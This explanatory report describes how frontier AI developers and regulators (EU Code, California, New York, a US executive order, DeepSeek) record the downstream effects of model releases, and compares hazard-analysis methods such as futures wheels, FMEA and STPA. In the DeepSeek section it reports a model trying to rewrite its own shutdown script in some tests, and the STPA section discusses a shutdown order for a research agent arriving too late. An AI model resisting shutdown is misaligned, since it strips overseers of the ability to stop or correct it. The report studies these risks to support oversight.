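# Recording the downstream effects of frontier AI systems before release

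## What is recorded before a release, and what would count as an effect

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models and offer them as chatbots, coding tools and components of other companies' software. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it and usually publishes some of the results. The developer can also record how it expects people to use the model, how others may respond, and what those responses may lead to. This is a long-standing practice outside AI, where many governments ask for an impact statement, a document that sets out the expected consequences of a project, rule or product, before they approve it. AI developers adopted the practice much later and at first voluntarily, though laws now require parts of it.

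### The release decision

A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. Developers usually make this choice more than once per model, and the first time is usually before the public has heard of the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before launch. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In-house use should count as a release option because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company can already do damage there.

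The developer may next admit a few selected partners, or sell access to anyone who pays, through an app or an API (an interface by which other software sends requests to the model). Either way, the model stays on servers the developer controls. This is called structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that it lets the developer enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and cut people off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that starting with few users gives a fault less time and fewer users through which to cause harm before the developer updates or shuts down every hosted copy.

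The widest release option is to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without asking. The developer cannot take them back, so an analysis before an open-weight launch has less room for error than one before a hosted launch. The developer may not control the timing either. Stability AI put its image generator Stable Diffusion online as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a new assessment when a developer publishes an existing model's weights or lets customers train it further, if the old reports no longer fit.

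### First-, second- and third-order effects

A first-order effect is a direct effect of a release. Second-order effects are the reactions of people and institutions, and third-order effects are what those reactions cause. Job applications are a convenient example because researchers have examined every step.

For example, when an assistant can draft a tailored cover letter in one click, applying takes almost no effort and employers receive more applications. Applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute, according to The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. AI tools explain part of that rise, but the figure doesn't show how much. *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad...* (Royle, 2026) reports a larger increase on the hiring platform Greenhouse, where applications per recruiter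 rose by 412%. But Greenhouse sells a remedy for the problem, and applications per recruiter also rise when firms employ fewer recruiters.

Some employers respond to AI-written applications by leaving the first round of sorting to software, with automated chats and video interviews that a model ranks. Others stop trusting cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs that introduced a one-click letter writer in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. The correlation between employer contact and the platform's reputation score, which is based on past work, rose by 22%. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no past work to show. The study compares the periods before and after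 the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the platform's tool may not account for the whole drop.

Applicants then adapt to the model that screens their résumés. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés, then used the same models as judges. Most of the models favoured their own text over the human original, even with quality held constant. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. This gives applicants a reason to find out which model an employer uses. Greenhouse has begun letting job seekers signal sincere interest by marking a vacancy as a "dream job", but only once a month.

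The evidence gets weaker down the chain, from platform counts to correlations to a simulation, and the effect on hiring is even less settled. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated a model of the Freelancer.com market before language models, then simulated it without written applications as a sign of ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied actual data from about five months after the launch and found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. These results conflict less than they seem to, because total hiring per job fell by only 1.5% in the simulation, even though Galdin and Silbert assumed that the letter had lost all its value. The large change was in who got hired, which overall totals do not measure.

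The flood of applications could also be counted as a second-order effect, since it is itself a reaction by applicants. Whether an effect is called first-order or second-order matters less than naming who reacts to what.

### Tests, scenarios and forecasts

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries. In early 2023, such a test would have shown that a good language model could write a decent cover letter, which was the selling point. The trouble arose because applicants sent millions of these letters at once and employers could not tell which ones had taken any effort. Foreseeing this required knowledge of recruiters' workloads and the purpose of cover letters, which longer testing of the model would not have provided.

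For other harms, the risk depends mostly on the model's capability. For example, whether one person could build a biological weapon with the model's help depends heavily on how good that help is. Safety teams therefore write a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a given harm with the model, and how. A specific route within a threat model is called a pathway.

A scenario is a written chain of events from a release to an outcome, with its conditions stated. A forecast attaches a likelihood to an event, ideally with a date, so that anyone can later check whether it was right. In the Star's report, career coach Jeremy Schifeling describes students who grow desperate and buy tools that automate everything, after which recruiters raise the bar again. This is a small scenario with desperation as its condition and no date or probability. The report also includes an estimate by analysts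 at the research firm Gartner that by 2028 about one in four job applicants could be fake. That is closer to a forecast, though the word "could" would make it hard to score. Scenarios are good for finding consequences nobody had thought of, but they are easy to believe for the wrong reason, because each added detail makes the story more vivid even as it makes the whole chain less probable.

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to act if it is met after launch. For the letter writer, the platform might have to label machine-written text if the link between letters and callbacks weakened by a set amount. A look-back is a comparison, made after launch, of the document's predictions with what happened.

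### Who writes, who reads and who decides

Developers record this material in several kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it assesses and what it does when they rise. Anthropic published the first one, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report assesses a developer's models together, including unreleased ones, and comes out on a schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to one every three to six months. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends the approach of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for judging whether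 a model is safe enough for open-weight release.

At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, are told afterwards. But if the case for deployment relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report, and the public gets a redacted version.

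At OpenAI, by contrast, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. In both companies, the executives responsible for revenue also make the final decision on risk.

Little of this paperwork would have detected the hiring loop. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI closely tracks only capabilities whose potential harm meets five criteria. For instance, the harm must be measurable, and it must be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", and a slow loss of trust in job applications fails at least that criterion. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other effects on society to its usage rules and separate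 research. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company can hardly make a launch depend on something it can't measure. But it means that the documents that most constrain a release mostly leave out second- and third-order effects.

### Five possible outcomes

To judge whether a document mattered, compare what the developer did with what it had planned before anyone read the analysis.

| Outcome | What the developer does, compared with its earlier plan |
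|---|---|
| Cancelled | Drops the release |
| Delayed | Releases later than the date it had set |
| Narrowed | Offers the model to fewer people, with fewer functions or on more controlled terms, such as paid access in place of open weights |
| Given added safeguards | Keeps the date and the audience, and adds filters, monitoring or identity checks |
| Unchanged | Releases as planned |

The rows run roughly from the most costly outcome for the developer to the least, though shutting out most customers for a year costs more than a week's delay. Many releases will fit two rows, typically because engineers build a safeguard during a delay. In that case, it makes sense to count the higher row and note the other. A cancellation can also look like a long delay until enough time has passed. "Unchanged" does not imply failure, since going ahead was the right decision if the analysis was sound and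 the risk was low.

The options open to OpenAI's advisory group fit the table fairly well. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation (in practice often a delay), or propose different deployment conditions or more safeguards. Outright cancellation is not one of its options, although the company commits to halting development at the most dangerous level of capability until it has specified adequate protections. The group also aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its influence would therefore probably show up mainly in the lower half of the table.

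### Why an effect is hard to prove

Suppose a company completes an analysis and then postpones its launch by a month. To know whether the analysis caused the delay, one would need to know when the company would have launched without it, which nobody can observe.

The hiring researchers faced the same difficulty but had ways around it. Freelancer.com offered its letter-writing tool only to members on certain paid plans, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers who had access with workers who did not. Galdin and Silbert had no market without written signals to observe, so they simulated one from detailed records of bids and hires. Neither method is available for a release decision, which involves one model, one company and one date. Comparing companies that write long analyses with companies that write short ones does not help much either, because a cautious company is likely to write more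 and to hold back more releases, even if the writing has no effect.

Freelancer.com also shows how easily the table can mislead. The company gave only some users access to its tool, but access depended on their membership plan, so the narrow release alone is no evidence that anyone had worried about consequences. Bugs, a shortage of computing power or a rival's announcement can also delay a launch. And the same test result can influence both the document and the decision. If everyone in the meeting already knows that the model helped a tester break into a hospital's network, the write-up has little further effect on what they decide.

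The opposite error, missing an effect that the review did have, is also possible. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and it expects to reuse old safeguards for most launches. The safeguards may therefore be in place by the time the advisory group reads the report, and the release goes ahead "unchanged" even though OpenAI built them because it expected the review.

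What companies publish also distorts the count. They publish system cards with the models they release, so a cancelled model will often have no system card, and outsiders may be least likely to hear about the strongest effects. But a company that holds a model back for safety has strong reason to publicize it, and some reason to describe a commercial delay as caution. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

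The last problem is timing. Anthropic sometimes puts a model into internal use between two risk reports and reviews that decision in the next report. The review may improve later decisions but cannot have changed that one, though Anthropic does make the order of events clear. When staff write a document before a launch but after executives have decided to go ahead, outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that shaped the decision. To do so, they would need the launch plan as it stood before the analysis, the drafts, and some evidence that the decision-makers learned something new from them. OpenAI keeps internal records of what its advisory group receives and decides, and employees may ask for a summary, but the public gets only the company's own account of its reasons.

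## What laws and codes require developers to write down

Until recently, developers could decide what to write down before a release and whether to show it to anyone. In the European Union and California they no longer can, at least for the worst harms. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes one way to do this. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security and divides them into numbered measures. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

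### The EU Code, from risk list to release decision

The first document is a safety framework, which the company must approve at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval.

For each model, the company then identifies systemic risks under Measure 2.1. Four are included automatically: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also compile other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as major accidents, economic security, public mental health and concentration of power. It then decides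 which are systemic. Some of the wording suits second- and third-order effects well. The company must consider whether a risk is "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can set off others, and the possible sources of risk include the number of users and interactions with other AI systems.

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail, for every risk on the final list. The glossary defines such a scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", so a company can end the scenario once the harm has happened, without describing how governments, competitors or the public would respond.

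The company next gathers evidence. Some is independent of the model, such as past incidents, trend forecasts and interviews with experts or affected people (Measure 3.1), and some comes from testing the model (Measure 3.2). The company then uses risk modelling to develop the scenarios into pathways (Measure 3.3), and must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate may be a probability distribution, or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, but it may also be a one-word score such as "moderate", which nobody can later show was wrong.

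To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't fit. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, for tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Judging that accuracy means comparing past assessments with what happened later, but none of the ten commitments requires anyone to make the comparison.

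Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. These requirements cover in-house use as well as sales. But the company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code sets no maximum level of risk that applies to every company.

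### The Model Report

The company sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must cover the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products, its risk modelling results, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test (Measure 7.3).

Measure 7.2 is the most useful part for judging whether the analysis mattered. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders. If one of those conditions comes true, the company must update its report (Measure 7.6) with a fresh assessment, which could end in a recall. However, the immediate duty is only to redo the analysis within "a reasonable amount of time".

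The timing is a weak point because the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office has no guaranteed period in which to read it first. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape. The AI Office may therefore first see the detailed scenarios and test results three weeks after customers start using the model. The company must keep track of its key decisions and show them on request, which would help an investigator reconstruct the order of events.

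The public is entitled to much less. Companies must publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. They need not publish a report summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that scores no higher than a reference model on simple benchmarks and raises no materially different scenarios or risks. The reference model can be one already on the market before the Code came out, even if it never went through the full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no other reason to doubt its safety.

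### The duty to forecast the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires a company's framework to estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. For example, if its best model has reached the second of four tiers for cyberattack risk, the framework must estimate when a model will exceed the second tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, so the estimate indicates how long the company has to build them.

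This forecast is the easiest part of the Code to check afterwards, since the model either passes the tier in the stated period or doesn't. It covers the model's capability but not what people will do with it. Because the company decides when to train its next model, the estimate also partly reflects its own plans. A wide enough range would be hard to get wrong. Signatories also record their understanding that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change, so a poor forecast probably has little consequence for them.

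The forecast may also become outdated. Companies must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think they are inadequate, but new models can arrive several times a year. Measure 3.5 partly addresses this by requiring "best efforts" to collect information for the forecast after launch. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how evidence from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests at a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026.

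### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers fewer harms but requires developers to publish more of their documentation. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they launch a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risk from their in-house use of models.

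The law makes developers liable for what they write, though no state official approves a launch. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must keep the commitments in their frameworks. A vague framework therefore carries less legal risk for a developer than a precise one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

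A cut-off based on computing power lets a company know before training whether the law will apply. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that developers can stay just below the cut-off, and that a small amount of further training can change what a model does without crossing it. De Mooy would keep the cut-off as a first screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on how the company releases the model and how many people it reaches.

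### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the US federal government and selected "trusted partners" early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government gets access before the partners and can have a model for up to 30 days, according to TechTarget. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense among the bodies that had until 1 August to develop classified tests and a voluntary access scheme.

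As written, the executive order gives no one the power to stop a release. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, quotes its disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Events that summer make this less reassuring for developers. De Mooy recounts that the government used a separate power, an export control order, to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

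The White House has said it will keep the access framework secret, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers, whether developers must submit a written analysis, or what happens when the 30 days run out. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber test would help attackers and let developers train for it. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government could still publish the thresholds for review, as it does in export control, and let a release go ahead by default when the time expires.

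### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released a summary of its systemic-risk policy on 3 December 2026. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the policy as an internal framework, so it is closer to a company commitment than to a law. It covers almost the same four risks as the EU's compulsory list, but omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For each risk, it compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. A model weaker than the best open one is L1, and DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches the best open one but not the closed leaders is L2. It needs safeguards, an analysis of how close it comes to certain red lines, and approval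 from an ethics committee. A model that matches the closed leaders is L3, and DeepSeek keeps its weights private unless it can document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters aren't included in the download. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

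One drawback of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors release. If a competitor publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. The argument for this is that an attacker could use the competitor's model anyway. But if several companies reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve, and no company is accountable for the combined effect. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) also reports that the ethics committee includes members of the product and operations teams as well as security, legal and policy staff.

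The table sets the regimes side by side.

| Regime | What the developer supplies | When | Who sees it in full | What the public gets | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Framework and Model Report | Framework two weeks before market launch; report by launch, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | The developer; the Commission can demand restriction or recall |
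| SB 53 | Framework, transparency report and summaries of in-house risk | Transparency report by launch; in-house summaries usually quarterly | State emergency office, for the in-house summaries | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 | State regulator, for confidential filings | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | The developer |
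| Order 14409 | The model; any written requirements are secret | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government reviewers | No guaranteed disclosure | The developer, under the order's own terms |
| DeepSeek | Risk analysis and internal record of the safety margin | Before it publishes weights | Company staff and ethics committee | Statement in the model card with risks and reasons; no promise to publish the margin analysis | The company, through its ethics committee for L2 and L3 weights |

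### Enforcement

Under the AI Act, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although it does not approve models before release. The signatories discussed real-world evidence in July, about two weeks before these powers took effect, so companies and regulators were still working out what a good assessment contains.

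California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. A fine of that size would hardly determine whether a company launches a model, though a public lawsuit over a false risk statement might do more damage.

### Which downstream effects count

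The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The large volume of AI-written job applications probably doesn't meet the first condition, because a cheap, old model can write a cover letter. That condition excludes many second-order effects, since people often react most strongly to a capability once it has become common.

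Job losses are a closer case. If only the newest models can do most of an accountant's work, the resulting unemployment depends on high-impact capabilities, and "economic security" is among the examples that a company must draw on. A developer could therefore list mass unemployment as a systemic risk. It would then have to write scenarios, estimate probability and severity, and explain how much unemployment it considers acceptable, which few companies will volunteer to do. One safety framework on the website of METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the four compulsory risks as its "primary" categories and adds any further risks specific to the model's capabilities. This complies with the Code and lets the company decide whether to include job losses.

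Many organisations' dependence on the same few suppliers is harder to fit into a Model Report. Each report covers one developer's model, or several closely related ones, so no single report would describe the whole problem. De Mooy notes that customers learned of this dependence without warning when Anthropic's models went offline. The harm there came from the withdrawal of a model. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the remedies for unacceptable risk, but it doesn't expressly require developers to assess how a recall would affect the hospitals or banks that use the model.

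California's definition is much narrower. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes job losses because lost wages are not property damage and unemployment is not a single incident. California's threshold is still far below the one for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

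DeepSeek's policy covers risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, so it also leaves out most economic effects. Manipulation is the main social harm that both DeepSeek and the EU name. Analysts who want to cover other social harms will get little help from the legal lists in finding them.

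## How to list the consequences of a release

Legal lists name a few harms to look for, but developers need a method to find what else a release might cause. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Such methods exist, mostly in corporate planning and safety engineering. Some start from the product's success and others from its faults, and the choice matters because a method rarely finds consequences far from its starting point.

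To compare them, suppose a developer is about to release an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) that finds and repairs flaws in software. Every paying customer will get it. The product and all its figures are invented.

### The futures wheel

A futures wheel is a diagram of consequences arranged in rings. A group writes a development in the middle of a board and asks what would happen next. The answers form the first ring. The group then asks the same question about each answer to fill the second ring, and again to fill the third. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapts the method for AI products by putting the product's mainstream use in the middle, rather than its launch. Participants add a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. They then mark each one as a benefit, a risk or neutral,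 group the consequences, and propose remedies for the risks. The workshops had four to seven people and lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Smaller groups run short of ideas, and people in larger groups spend too long waiting to speak.

For the repair agent, the middle of the board might read "most software companies use the agent every day". In the first ring, customers repair their own code faster and hire fewer junior security testers. Criminals also subscribe, to look for flaws to exploit. Customers also scan the open-source software in their products, which is free to use and which volunteers often maintain. The table follows the effects of this scanning outwards.

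| Ring | What happens | Why | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Volunteer maintainers receive far more flaw reports | Customers scan the open-source code they depend on and send in what the agent finds | Reporting costs customers almost nothing, and many of them scan the same code |
| Second | Repairs slow down | Maintainers must check every report and every proposed repair, including duplicates and false alarms | Reports arrive faster than maintainers can check them, and nobody pays for more help |
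| Third | Criminals widely exploit a flaw that someone had reported but nobody had repaired | The report waits in the queue until its finder publishes the flaw or a criminal finds it independently | Many organisations use the software, and the maintainers have not spotted that this report is urgent |

The second ring leads to the third if the agent raises the number of reports above what maintainers can check. Suppose a project's maintainers can check ten reports a week and used to receive four. If the agent raises that to eight, they can still keep up. If it raises it to 25, the backlog grows by 15 reports a week. After nine weeks, 135 reports are waiting, and maintainers who work in order of arrival will take more than 13 weeks to reach a new one. People who find flaws often give maintainers 90 days before they publish, so from then on some flaws would become public before a maintainer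 had read the report. The developer could ask maintainers before launch how many reports they can check.

An agent that also writes repairs does not by itself solve the problem it creates. A maintainer still has to check that a stranger's repair doesn't break something else, and an accepted repair protects only the organisations that install it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that cost, distribution and a lack of staff can delay adoption even when a fix exists.

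The futures wheel is good at finding reactions, because its users ask what people do next at every ring. There is some evidence that its structure helps. In six workshops on a chatbot companion, Govers and colleagues found that teams using the wheel or an empathy map (a record of what one affected person sees, hears, thinks and feels) clearly outperformed teams with a blank board.

The wheel's main weakness is that a group can only follow branches it knows something about. If nobody in the room has maintained an open-source project, the branch may stop at "maintainers get useful reports", and the rule that everyone must agree could remove the one dissenting note. The wheel also grows quickly. Five answers to each question produce 155 entries in three rings, so groups have to prune early, when they know least. Because the branches only spread outwards, the wheel also doesn't show where they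 meet. For example, the exploited flaw is worse if criminals are using the same agent, but their use of it is on a different branch.

### Consequence scanning

Consequence scanning is a quick method that Doteveryone, a British think tank, published in 2019 for product teams to use repeatedly during development. The team lists the product's intended and unintended consequences and decides which good ones to pursue and which bad ones to reduce. It then sorts the consequences into those it can act on, those it can only influence and those it can only monitor.

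This sorting is useful for the repair agent. The developer can act on part of the maintainers' workload because it controls how its agent sends reports. It could merge duplicates from different customers, or send only reports that include a tested repair. It cannot hire maintainers for thousands of projects, so the rest of the workload is something to monitor.

None of the method's questions cover what follows from each consequence, so a team can answer them all without getting past the first ring of consequences. Evidence on whether such question sheets work is also limited. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had classroom teams complete one of three assessment forms for an invented video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job candidates. It concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms, which is encouraging but gives little indication of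 how many harms they overlook.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from faults. The aerospace and car industries have used it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. A team divides a process into steps and asks how each step could fail, what would cause the failure and what its effects would be. The team then scores each failure, typically from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

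One step for the repair agent is writing the repair, which can fail by removing the flaw but breaking another function. If this failure scores 7 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, multiplying the scores gives 140. That number is less exact than it looks, because the scores are only rankings and an 8 does not mean twice the harm of a 4. A rare catastrophe scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, so it can rank below a moderate nuisance scored 4, 4 and 4, which gets 64.

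FMEA covers failures thoroughly, but it is much less likely to reveal the maintainers' backlog, because the agent can find real flaws, describe them correctly and still send maintainers more reports than they can handle. An analyst could list "too many correct reports" as a failure, but only after thinking of it some other way. Engineers seem to need help thinking of such consequences. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people at Google to list the harms of an email summariser without assistance. Most began with ways the feature or the model could fail, rather than with who would use it and for what.

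### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. It has four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and for the feedback that comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
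3. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each dangerous case might occur, and turn the answers into safety requirements.

Mylius applied this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's confidential code. One of the commands is the security team's order to shut the agent down, and one danger is that the order comes too late. Mylius traced a possible delay to pressure to finish an important project and to security staff who lacked the authority to overrule research managers. A list of faulty components would probably not have included either cause.

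Mylius demonstrated STPA on only one scenario. He compared the results with an earlier safety case sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A pilot at Google, which Mylius also describes, is better evidence of how much work STPA takes and how much it helps. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied it to service reliability and found several defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

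Whether STPA finds second- and third-order effects depends on where the analysts draw the boundary of the system. Mylius drew it around the AI company and left the internet outside. With the same boundary, an STPA of the repair agent would cover the developer's filters and shutdown procedures but not the maintainers. If the analysts include the maintainers as controllers, they examine what happens when maintainers release a repair too late in the third stage, and why they might do so in the fourth. The flood of reports then appears as overloaded feedback. To find this branch, the analysts have to know that maintainers belong in the diagram.

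### Scenarios written by affected people

The people who will live with a release can supply some of the knowledge needed to list its consequences. Organisers describe the technology in plain terms and ask participants for a short story about how it affects someone's life in a given place and year. They then sort the stories by the kind of impact described. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) reviews research suggesting that experts are prone to wishful thinking about what a technology will do, which is one reason to ask others. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had earlier collected such stories about generative AI in the news and identified 50 types of impact in them, grouped under ten themes.

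An open-source maintainer asked to write about the repair agent would very likely start with its effect on their inbox. Maintainers could also say how many reports they can check in a week, which the developer needs to know and probably hasn't found out.

People who write stories about a release's effects describe the part of the world they know. A software maintainer, for example, may have no idea which hospitals run the software. A story about one person also tends to leave out harms that are small for each individual but large in total. How often a theme comes up reflects the writers' worries rather than its likelihood. Before launch, outsiders can't write about a product that the developer is keeping secret, but the developer can describe a hypothetical tool with similar abilities, in enough detail to get specific answers.

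### Lists written with a language model

Researchers have tried to get some of this breadth with less effort by using language models. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that builds a grid with affected groups as rows and kinds of AI error as columns. Each cell becomes an unfinished story, for example about a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects, and a language model or crowd worker completes it by describing the harm. The study covered hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, content moderation and the monitoring of employees' messages. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers produced 4,113 answers, of which only 7% were nonsensical or described no harm.

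The researchers counted how many different kinds of harm came up for each affected group. In message monitoring, the average was about 14 for the crowd, 14 for the model and 19 for both together. This suggests that people and models find different harms, and the mix of harms did differ between them in most scenarios. But the combined list drew on six answers per story, three from the crowd and three from the model, while each separate list drew on only three. Six answers from the crowd alone might have narrowed the difference.

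Nine professionals in responsible AI reviewed AHA!'s output and found harms they believed they would have missed. They also warned that the tool could replace thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. Its columns are mostly errors, so, much like FMEA, it tends to miss harms from products that work.

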